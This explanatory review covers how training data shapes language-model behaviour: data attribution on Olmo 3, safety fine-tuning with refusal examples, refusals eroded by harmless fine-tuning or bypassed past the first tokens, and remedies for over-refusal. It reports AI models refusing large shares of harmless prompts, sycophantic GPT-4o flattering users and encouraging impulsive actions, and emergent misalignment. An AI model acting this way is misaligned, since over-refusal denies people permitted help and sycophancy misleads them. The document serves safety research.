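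The probe did seem to work for ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had barely become an assistant and scored like the mid-trained model on everything else. For both-sides framing, Rosser and Lee also used the judge's ranking to remove more and more data. The behaviour declined, but just as fast as when they removed data at random.

These failures could mean that the attribution methods don't work, so Rosser and Lee tested the methods on a case with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the risky advice causes emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour well beyond finance. The researchers then used each method to remove 6,000 examples.

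| Method of removal | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe clearly can find harmful data. EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than activation differences did, yet it did little better than chance at reducing misalignment, so the number of examples a method correctly identifies doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing them. But this problem was much easier than finding whatever teaches both-sides framing, which may be spread thinly over thousands of examples. Here, half of the data was bad and came from a single recognisable source.

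The judge's prompt may also have worsened its performance on some behaviours. For every behaviour, the prompt told the judge to look for the same signs of indirect influence, such as deference and hedging, which are sensible signs of bad advice but poorly suited to detecting bold text.

Another experiment did not require attribution. Rosser and Lee deleted every double asterisk, the marker for bold text, from the training data. The share of the model's answers that used bold did not fall.

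Rosser and Lee also trained the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Political leanings and both-sides framing still appeared, even though a coding dataset contains little that would obviously teach either. Bold text and validation of feelings were weaker than after the full mix, and refusal did not increase. When they added the examples most associated with refusal to the coding data, refusal came back. This is good evidence that those examples cause refusal, since removing them and restoring them both had the expected effect.

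### Taught or elicited

Rosser and Lee's explanation is that SFT teaches the model some new behaviours and elicits others that are already part of an assistant character the model picked up earlier. SFT elicits these by getting the model to act as an assistant more consistently. If that is right, almost any chat data could elicit the whole character, and no particular examples would be responsible for both-sides framing.

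To test this, they looked for the behaviours in the mid-trained model before any SFT. That model often goes off task, so it could score low because it is incoherent rather than because it has a different character. They therefore started its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only the responses that were usable as assistant answers. This closed the entire gap with the fine-tuned model for some behaviours, but sizeable gaps remained for bold text, refusal and validation of feelings.

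In a stricter test, they took responses from the published Olmo 3 reasoning model after SFT, cut them off just before the behaviour appeared and had both models continue them. Most behaviours also appeared in the mid-trained model's continuations. Refusal and validation of feelings were the exceptions, and Rosser and Lee conclude that SFT taught those two.

Validation of feelings doesn't fit the theory well, because the training data seems to teach it, yet filtering did not remove it. Filtering may only work on behaviours the data teaches, but it evidently doesn't work on all of them, at least with these methods.

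The distinction helps explain a result from Tülu 3, which often ended its maths solutions with "I hope it is correct". Murray and colleagues found the phrase in more than 100,000 training examples. When a problem came in two numbered parts, the response included the phrase 93% of the time. When they trained on the same problems with the phrase deleted, the model never used it. Deleting the phrase worked where deleting bold markup failed, probably because a model is unlikely to write that sentence unless SFT trains it to, whereas bold text is common.

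### How far the result generalises

The fine-tuned model in the main experiment learned the format of a reasoning model, separating its reasoning cleanly from its answer in 97.6% of responses. But only 49% of its responses were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 98% for the published model. A full SFT run has a hundred times as much data and updates all the parameters, so it could teach things that the small run could only elicit. Filtering might therefore matter more in a full run.

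Mid-training is probably the larger complication. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data into that stage to prepare the model for SFT, including Tülu 3's SFT data and a range of reasoning traces. They also used examples that Tülu 3's developers had filtered out of their final dataset. Since the Olmo 3 SFT data derives partly from Tülu 3's, removing an example from SFT may leave the same example, or a closely related one, in the 100 billion tokens of mid-training. It is fair to describe the remaining behaviour as elicited by SFT, but training data may still have taught it.

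Rosser and Lee checked this by repeating part of the experiment on the model from before mid-training. At first only 0.6% of that model's responses were usable, and it needed four times as much training, but it then showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering, which they tested here on only two behaviours, worked somewhat better, especially for validation of feelings at 10%. Coding data alone brought out less of the assistant character than it had in the mid-trained model. Mid-training therefore seems to explain only part of the result.

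### Why failed filtering does not rule out new examples

Adding a new SFT example can change a model much more than deleting an existing one. Suppose the model already gives the word "valid" a probability of 0.9 at some point in a reply. The gradient on that word's score is its probability minus its target. If an existing example contains "valid" at that point, the target is 1 and the gradient is −0.1, so deleting the example removes only a small update. If a new example has a different word there, the target for "valid" is 0 and the gradient is 0.9, which is nine times as large and in the opposite direction.

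Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared reweighting training examples with rewriting them. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For each of four open models, they used influence functions to select 2.5% of the SFT data, then retrained after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their responses. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had small, erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as confident answers made them abstain less.

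Refusal followed a similar pattern in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. After ordinary SFT, the model's safety score on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak was 0.792. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal barely changed the score (0.784), while rewriting their responses as refusals raised it to 0.880. Rewriting random examples as refusals gave only 0.795, so the choice of examples mattered for making the model safer. It hardly mattered for making the model less safe, since rewriting examples to encourage compliance lowered the score to 0.334 with the selected examples and 0.346 with random ones.

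The safer model's score on XSTest fell from 0.516 to 0.252, which Luo and colleagues attribute to over-refusal. However, its score on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts improved.

The experiment on bold text is a reason not to expect too much from rewriting. Rosser and Lee stripped the asterisks from documents that contained bold, turning them into demonstrations of plain text, but the documents still had no measurable effect. A longer or stronger training run might have changed that. Luo and colleagues say their approach suits behaviours with an obvious opposite response, such as refusal, and leave other behaviours to future work.

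### What follows for each correction

This evidence best supports adding refusal examples to correct unsafe answers. In Olmo 3, refusal depended on identifiable SFT examples, didn't emerge from coding data, and returned when those examples were added back. A developer whose model answers harmful requests has good reason to think the number and kind of refusals in the training mix matter.

The evidence is less direct for excessive refusal, because Rosser and Lee measured refusals of potentially harmful requests, not harmless ones. But if particular examples cause refusals, some of them could well cause wrong refusals, as with the iPhone 13. The developer could then either delete those examples or add boundary examples.

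Murray and colleagues tested both options on a related failure. About 250 examples in Tülu 3's data correct false claims in questions about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also rejected true claims in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the corrections reduced this error, and so did adding questions with true premises and straightforward answers. Every version of the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

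Attribution helps least with bland or unstable personas. When people call a model generic, they tend to mean traits like both-sides framing and bold text, and filtering barely affected either. Finding and deleting dull examples in the SFT data is therefore unlikely to give a model much character. Adding style demonstrations could still work, since they push the model towards new behavior, but the filtering experiments provide no evidence either way.

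Models learn some facts about a persona from a few examples. Only 220 of the 940,000 prompts in Tülu 3's dataset were about the model's identity, but they were enough to make it sometimes claim that other companies' models also came from the Allen Institute.

### Failures that come from later training

All of this assumes the developer is searching the right dataset. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a failure in OLMo 2 that came from DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, after SFT, but complied with many of them after DPO.

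Goodfire adapted the activation-difference method to preference data by subtracting the activations for each rejected response from those for the chosen one. In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was harmful, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs instead cut harmful responses by 78%. Adding refusals to the SFT data might have helped a little, but the same DPO data would then have pushed the model back towards compliance. Olmo 3 may have a similar problem, since *Where do LLM values come from* reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 instruct model became safer during SFT and less safe during DPO.

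In the best-known case of this kind, the likely cause was a reward signal rather than a set of examples. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with SFT and then with RL, which combines several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

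People tend to rate agreeable answers highly. OpenAI believes that the new signal, which was based on user ratings, combined with other changes in the update to weaken the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

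A developer looking only at the symptom might have called this a persona failure and written demonstrations of a franker assistant. If RL had then kept rewarding agreement, the demonstrations would probably have lost much of their effect.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem because none of its launch checks measured sycophancy. The new model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

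## Unsafe answers: adding examples of refusal

Rosser and Lee's experiments with Olmo 3 support correcting unsafe answers by adding refusals to the training data, but they don't show how many refusals a developer needs or which ones. Bianchi and colleagues measured the effect of the number of refusals in 2023, and later research has focused more on which ones to add.

### A few hundred refusals

Many open chat models in 2023 had been trained to follow instructions but had little or no safety training. Bianchi and colleagues made one by training LLaMA 7B on 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions with machine-written answers. They read 50 of its responses to malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe.

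"Safety-Tuned LLaMAs" used 2,000 hostile questions from a collection that Anthropic had gathered by paying people to try to provoke a model into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote safe responses, most of them refusals, and the researchers reviewed these by hand. They then trained a series of models on the same 20,000 instructions plus different numbers of these safe examples.

Adding 100 examples made the responses less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to make them much less harmful. The paper gives the useful amount as about 3% of the fine-tuning data. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.16 with no refusals and 77.09 with 2,000. But the model with 2,000 refusals also gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. BoolQ doesn't measure this because it contains no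 requests for help with things like killing weeds.

The form of the prompts mattered as well as their number. Bianchi and colleagues had turned each question into an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." Models trained on the questions later obeyed harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions. An equal mix of questions and instructions worked about as well as instructions alone. Even the model trained without safety data tended to disagree with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it wrote an argument for the same claim when told to. A refusal example apparently doesn't teach a model to refuse every request on the same subject, so developers should write the prompts for these examples in the forms that real requests take.

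The 3% figure comes from models with no prior safety training, and Bianchi and colleagues did not establish whether larger models need more examples. Most developers today start from a model that already refuses harmful requests and want to teach it something else, such as summarising documents, without losing the refusals.

### Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat after further training on Alpaca and a similar dataset, Dolly. Neither dataset is meant to teach anything harmful, but both models became less safe, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety declined more for some kinds of harm than for others. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect after training on mathematics, code and classifying film reviews.

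The size of the loss varies widely by model and task. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two chat models on three ordinary tasks and tested them on 330 harmful instructions. The unsafe-response rate of Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries, 15.4% after database queries, and 3.3% after school mathematics. A Gemma model of the same size started at 1.8% and never rose above 2.9%.

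*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger drops in safety on the same test. After training on just 100 Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct went from 6.2% unsafe responses to 75.4%. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. A version first trained on 256 safety examples went from 0% to 85.7%, and one first trained on about 10,000 refusals went from 0% to 59.6%.

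These runs updated every parameter, at two and a half times the learning rate the researchers had used for the safety training. They also lowered the original model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0. With LoRA, the unsafe-response rate was 2.4% after 100 examples, lower than before training, but it reached 44.8% after 5,000. A developer with a small dataset can thus avoid much of the damage by using a gentler method such as LoRA, but this works less well as the dataset grows.

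Researchers disagree about the cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists more than half a dozen explanations, some about the data and some about how models store what they learned in safety training. One popular idea is that certain harmless examples push the parameters in the same direction as harmful examples do. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites research in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats reduced safety the most.

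Those examples do not seem to be the whole explanation, because removing them only partly prevented the loss of safety. Guo and colleagues trained on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, and the unsafe-response rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A second way of ranking the examples helped less, and for one of the three models it did worse than random choice. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a possible mathematical reason why such screening fails. Early updates can avoid the parameters that safety depends on, but the curvature of the loss function then bends later updates towards them. In this theory, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies it by 16.

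Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests but no longer acts on that detection. They converted the activations at each layer into scores for words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. In the damaged model, the refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. Copying the safe model's final-layer activations into the damaged model at the first word of the response recovered 96.9% of the difference between the two models. This result is less impressive than it looks, because a model converts its final layer's output directly into the next word, so copying that output was almost bound to reproduce which word came next.

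The ease of repair is better evidence that the model kept most of its knowledge of what is harmful. After the 100-example runs, ten safety examples brought the unsafe-response rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 harmless examples. Ten examples could hardly have taught the model to recognize the 11 kinds of harm in the test. However, a rate of 0% could also mean that the model had started to refuse far too much, and the knowledge and reading tests that Guo and colleagues used to check for side effects would not detect this.

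Fine-tuning data should include some refusals even when the model is being trained for another purpose. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) proves, within its theoretical framework, that safety data limits the loss of safety and that the trade-off improves when the safety data overlaps with the task data. This fits what Bianchi and colleagues found about questions and instructions.

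### Four types of safety example

A model can learn several quite different behaviors from a dataset of safe responses. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) sorted the 2,483 examples that Bianchi and colleagues had released. They used WildGuard, a classifier that labels prompts as harmful or harmless and responses as refusals or answers.

| Type | Prompt | Response |
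|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, refused | Outline steps to steal from Starbucks | Declines and suggests legal ways to get what the user wants |
| Harmful prompt, answered safely | Research religions with customs that others find intolerable | Discusses controversial practices and urges respect |
| Harmless prompt, refused | Research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky | Objects that robbery is illegal and doesn't describe the laws |
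| Harmless prompt, answered | Demonstrate how to cook something | Asks what the user would like to cook |

The robbery example trains a model to be overcautious, which is the fault XSTest measures. Some of the overcaution that Bianchi and colleagues observed may therefore have come from mistakes in their data as well as from the number of refusals.

Pham and colleagues added 50 examples of one of four types to 20,000 Alpaca examples, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA, and repeated the test with ten random draws. Refusals of harmful prompts reduced harm the most, and general helpfulness was about the same for all four types. This is good evidence for adding refusals to correct unsafe answers. Answers to harmless prompts are still useful because they are meant to limit over-refusal.

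### Choosing refusals by kind of harm

Pham and colleagues then compared ways of choosing examples. One drew at random from the whole pool. Another took equal numbers from each category of harm, such as violence or fraud, and a third did the same using only refusals of harmful prompts. A reward model scored the responses to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). With no safety examples in the training data, the average score was 2.37.

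| Safety examples added | Random | Diverse | Diverse, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Selection matters most when examples are few. At 150 examples, diverse refusals beat random choice by 0.29. At 1,000, the lead is only 0.04, which is within the reported margins of error. A random sample of that size contains plenty of refusals from every common category. The exception is at 50 examples, where the lead is also small, probably because so few examples have little effect however they are chosen.

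The number of examples has a larger effect than how they are selected. With 250 random examples the score is 0.95, clearly better than 1.19 with 150 carefully chosen ones. Interpolating between the random scores suggests that 150 chosen examples work about as well as 205 random ones. Now that a language model can write refusals easily, a developer might prefer to generate another 55 and skip the selection. The main argument against doing so is that over-refusal rose with the number of examples under all the refusal-based methods that Pham and colleagues tested. Over-refusal also depends on what each refusal contains. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that, with 256 to 2,048 safety examples, models trained only on the reasons for declining refused fewer harmless prompts than models trained on refusal statements.

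The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% more data. This seems to refer to a score of 1.39 with 100 examples, but 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%. The score also came from a different selection method, which did slightly worse with 150 examples (1.44) than with 100.

Pham and colleagues present their method as a way to preserve earlier safety training, but the model named in their main experiment, Llama 2 7B, is the base version, which had none. Its score with 50 random examples (2.16) is also much closer to that of the base Llama 3 model (2.09) than to that of Llama 3 Instruct (1.28). The main experiment therefore probably measured how quickly a model learns to refuse rather than how well it retains earlier safety training. Choosing diverse refusals also lowered the score in smaller tests on models that did have safety training. With 100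 examples, it fell from 0.83 to 0.70 for Llama 3 Instruct and from 1.09 to 0.97 for Qwen2.5 Instruct.

Fourteen or so categories of harm are a coarse measure of diversity. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many thousands of features. Some features respond to recognisable subjects, such as biological weapons or copyright law. The researchers kept the features that were active more often on safety prompts than on general ones, then chose 1,200 prompts one at a time, each time taking the prompt that added the most new features per word.

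A model trained on these prompts was safer on all six test sets than one trained on 1,200 random prompts from the same source. On two sets of disguised harmful requests, the unsafe-response rate fell from 24.3% to 17.3% and from 19.7% to 10.0%. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to wider coverage of risks. But they also tested a set of prompts chosen to cover as few features as possible, and it beat the random prompts on three of the six test sets. If coverage were the main cause, that set should have done worst on nearly all of them.

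Prompt length may be part of the explanation. When Li and colleagues counted new features per prompt instead of per word, the method favoured long prompts. The resulting model handled disguised requests fairly well but did worse on simple ones than a model trained on randomly chosen data. On one test, 5.8% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 1.7% for the model trained on random data.

Adding more refusals may help little after the first few thousand. In a larger comparison, one copy of a Llama 3.1 model was fine-tuned on 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge, a set of harmful prompts with safe responses, and another on all 19,000. The average unsafe-response rate was 2.3% with the sample and 2.0% with the full set. Both models refused roughly half of the harmless prompts in five tests of over-refusal.

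### When refusals on one topic seem to work everywhere

One result appears to contradict the case for diversity. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse to write political manipulation but still answer factual questions about elections. They used about 40,000 harmful prompts, all political. On three general safety benchmarks, which cover many other kinds of harm, the average unsafe-response rate fell from 26.26% to 0.14%.

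Over the same training, the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model refused rose from 2% to 74%. The model had mostly become more likely to refuse anything that sounded dangerous. When a model is trained on refusals about one subject, a fall in unsafe answers on other subjects is therefore weak evidence that it understands those subjects, unless the over-refusal rate also stays low.

### Self-Mined Hardness

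Public refusal datasets contain many prompts that a given model already handles correctly. SFT on these prompts changes the model very little, because it would have produced the target anyway. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, instead searched for the prompts that a model gets wrong some of the time.

The prompts were 5,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, most of them disguised in a role-play or a hypothetical story. The model being corrected generated 64 responses to each prompt, and three judge models voted on whether each response was harmful. A prompt's difficulty is the share of its responses that were harmful, so a prompt with 16 harmful responses out of 64 has a difficulty of 25%.

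Llama 3 8B Instruct never gave a harmful response to 2,607 of the prompts and gave only harmful responses to five others. Gupta, Shah and Zhang discarded both groups and kept the remaining 2,388 prompts, which had drawn both harmful and safe responses. The model could still improve on these prompts, and its safe responses could serve as training targets. The researchers picked one safe response at random for each prompt, so nobody had to write refusals and the targets were already in the model's style.

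They then sorted the prompts by difficulty and trained on the harder half. Most of the easier half would have taught the model little, since 76% of those prompts had drawn a harmful response in at most three of 64 attempts.

For harmless counterparts, they used WildJailbreak prompts that have the same elaborate framing but ask for something innocent. The model responded to each prompt four times. They kept the prompts that it answered helpfully at least once, and used one of those answers as the target. In the mixed training runs, harmful and harmless prompts alternated. The table shows the results on WildJailbreak for the 8-billion-parameter model and a smaller one, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. "Over-refusal" is the share of elaborately framed but harmless prompts that the model refused.

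| Training data | 8B: unsafe | 8B: over-refusal | 3B: unsafe | 3B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half plus harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half plus harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Training on harmful prompts alone nearly eliminated unsafe answers, but the models then refused most prompts that looked like a trick. Adding harmless counterparts prevented many of these refusals, with a fairly small loss of safety.

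Choosing the hardest prompts barely affected the results when the data had no harmless counterparts. When harmless counterparts were included, the hardest half gave fewer unsafe answers than a random half (5.1% against 7.9% for the larger model) but many more wrong refusals (49.0% against 30.0%). Selecting prompts by difficulty seems to be another way to adjust how cautious the model is.

None of the four training sets made either model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If every safe response to a harmful prompt counts as a refusal, Youden's $J$ for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.66 before training, 0.14 after training on the hardest half alone, and 0.46 or 0.62 with harmless counterparts. The smaller model shows the same pattern. $J$ gives equal weight to unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests, so a developer who is much more worried about unsafe answers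 could reasonably accept the extra refusals. In one case, however, the larger model lost the safety gain on WildGuardMix, a second set of disguised harmful prompts, where its unsafe-response rate rose from 3.2% to 4.4% after training on the random half with harmless counterparts.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang also trained a control model on its own answers to ordinary harmless prompts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of unsafe responses on ClearHarm, a set of openly harmful requests, rose from 1.1% to 6.8%. So fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when it trains only on its own answers to harmless prompts.

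Using a model's own responses can also leave gaps in the data. Self-Mined Hardness lost only five prompts for lack of a safe response, but it sampled 64 responses per prompt. López-Ávila and colleagues began with one attempt per prompt, adding an instruction to refuse, and got no acceptable refusal for 19.88% of the prompts. Retrying those prompts with stronger instructions reduced the loss to 0.20%. A pipeline that silently drops such prompts may well lose the ones the model most needs.

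### Refusals that hold only in the first few words

All the examples so far teach a model to decline from the start of its response. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They worry that safety training may change little beyond those opening words.

To see why this would be fragile, write the probability of a harmful response $h$ to a prompt $x$ as the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

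$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose the probability of a harmful response's first token is 0.8, and the probability of the rest given that token is 0.9. If training reduces the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the whole response falls from 0.72 to 0.0009. The model looks safe in tests, but if anything gets it past the first token, it is as likely as before to continue with the harmful answer.

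Qi and colleagues found two signs that real models work roughly like this. When they compared chat models with their base versions on harmful responses, the predictions differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that. They also had the base versions continue responses that opened with an apology. The opening "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the base Llama 2 model's rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1%, although the model had received no safety training. It had learned in pretraining that text that starts with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions.

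Ordinary refusal examples don't teach a model to stop once it has started to comply with a harmful request, because people don't write responses that do this. RL rarely teaches it either, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening to recover from.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote recovery examples, in which a response begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat to minimise

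$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

In the first term, $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of a harmful response and $r$ is the refusal that follows. Only the refusal counts towards the loss, so the model doesn't learn to produce the harmful opening. OpenAI's guide masks Marv's plain answers in the same way. Half the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model on ordinary prompts $x'$ with the original model's own answers $y'$, to preserve its normal behaviour. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2.

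Retraining with only 256 harmful prompts made the model much less likely to continue a response that had already started to comply. Qi and colleagues found that the original model went on to give a harmful answer in 42% to 57% of such cases, depending on how far the response had got, compared with 3% to 5% for the retrained model. Retraining lowered the model's win rate against an older model on a test of general helpfulness from 51.8% to 49.5%. The retrained model also lost less of its safety in later fine-tuning on harmless data, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

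Other researchers have tried to get the same recovery in different ways. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes training the model to emit a special reset token, which discards everything written so far and restarts the response. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers took the markers that normally open an assistant's turn and inserted them partway through harmful responses. The model's internal signs of harm were strong at these markers and became clearer as the response got longer, but they were much weaker in the generated text itself. This suggests that the model often has the information it needs to stop.

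Qi and colleagues also designed a loss for developers who are fine-tuning for another purpose. It strongly limits changes to the first five tokens of a response and only weakly limits changes to later ones. After training on dialogue summaries, Llama 2 7B Chat gave unsafe responses 3.2% of the time with this loss, compared with 23.4% with ordinary SFT, and its summaries were nearly as good. On school mathematics, where ordinary SFT had done little harm to safety, the new loss lowered accuracy by about four points.

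## Excessive refusal: adding harmless look-alikes and rewriting refusals

In most of the experiments above, the refusals that made models safer also increased over-refusal. To reduce over-refusal and keep the safety gain, a developer can add harmless look-alikes with helpful answers, which is the usual remedy, or keep the same prompts and reword the refusals.

### Refusal triggers

Most of the words in a harmful prompt are harmless. A request for help with a fake testimonial video may contain the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and a model that learns to refuse the request may also learn to refuse other requests containing those phrases. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call such phrases refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. The idea is broader than the lexical overfitting that Bianchi and colleagues described, because a trigger can be wording that does not sound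 alarming.

To extract the triggers, the researchers remove the harmful intent from a prompt and keep everything else. In their example, the harmful prompt asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet in an office and steal sensitive documents. GPT-4o lists the harmless events in the prompt, then rewrites the prompt with as few changes as possible. The new version asks how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". The researchers then give the new prompt to GPT-4o and repeat the extraction if it refuses to answer.

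They tested the idea on an "uncensored" Llama 3 8B, a public version that other developers had trained to stop refusing. Before safety training, it refused 3.6% of the extracted harmless prompts. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71.4%.

GPT-4o then rewrote the extracted prompts at three levels of similarity to the originals. Paraphrases that kept every detail were refused 70.6% of the time, and versions that could drop one detail were refused 64.3% of the time. The loosest versions, such as a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office, were refused 45.4% of the time. Refusals fell as the wording moved away from the training prompts, but 45.4% is still very high for such vague questions, so similarity to particular prompts can explain only part of the over-refusal.

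### Matched examples and generic ones

If triggers cause over-refusal, the extracted prompts should make good training examples. Xue and colleagues paired 248 of them with helpful answers and added the pairs to the refusals. For comparison, they trained other models on the same refusals plus about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca. The table shows averages over five sets of harmless prompts and three sets of harmful ones. It also shows the harmless half of JailbreakBench separately, because its prompts closely mirror harmful ones.

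| Model and harmless training data | Harmless prompts refused | JailbreakBench, harmless half refused | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | 6.5% | 10% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 89.6% | 96% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3, matched | 28.5% | 56% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5, before training | 3.9% | 6% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 67.5% | 90% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5, matched | 28.5% | 75% | 3.2% |

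The matched examples did far better with about one ninetieth of the data, and they lowered safety by only three or four points. They also did better when the researchers replaced SFT with RL, with Llama 3 refusing 18% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts after training with matched data and 67% after training with Alpaca.

The paper says over-refusal fell below its level before training, but its reported SFT figures show a rise in nine of the ten comparisons and no change in the tenth. Both models still refused more than half of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts.

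The Alpaca results also look unusually bad. That version of Llama 3 refused 95.75% of school mathematics problems. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, training the base version of Llama 3 8B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. Their model refused 41% of look-alikes from OR-Bench, while Xue and colleagues' model refused 99.85% of a similar set. Xue and colleagues' training settings may have made the generic data look worse than it usually is. They also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is a rough measure.

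It is unclear how closely the harmless examples must resemble the harmful prompts. When Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the versions that could drop one detail, it refused 54.6% of prompts from Koala, a set of everyday chat requests. That is nearly as many as with Alpaca (57.2%) and far more than with the original extracted prompts (21.1%). It would be surprising if losing a word like "legally" undid most of the benefit, and the comparison has no repeated runs. Still, the result gives developers some reason to write look-alikes directly from the harmful prompts in the training mix instead of taking them from a general collection.

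### Boundary pairs

López-Ávila and colleagues extended this approach. Training on their political refusals alone had left Qwen3-8B refusing 74% of XSTest's safe prompts. For each harmful prompt, they used a generator to write a boundary pair, made up of a harmful paraphrase and a harmless counterpart. In one test pair, the harmless prompt asks what part the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, while the harmful one asks the model to argue that the force's conduct was malicious and deserves condemnation.

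Many people would call that second request ordinary political opinion, and López-Ávila and colleagues accept that each deployment needs its own boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. Generated pairs can also contain mistakes. For example, another harmless prompt asks about the effects of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan that never happened.

The researchers added about 5,000 harmless prompts from such pairs to the training mix, with answers from Qwen3-8B itself, then tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. Wrong refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals of the harmful prompts fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model therefore refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts and 64 fewer harmful ones. Youden's $J$ rose from 0.59 to 0.84, so the model became better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart as well as less cautious.

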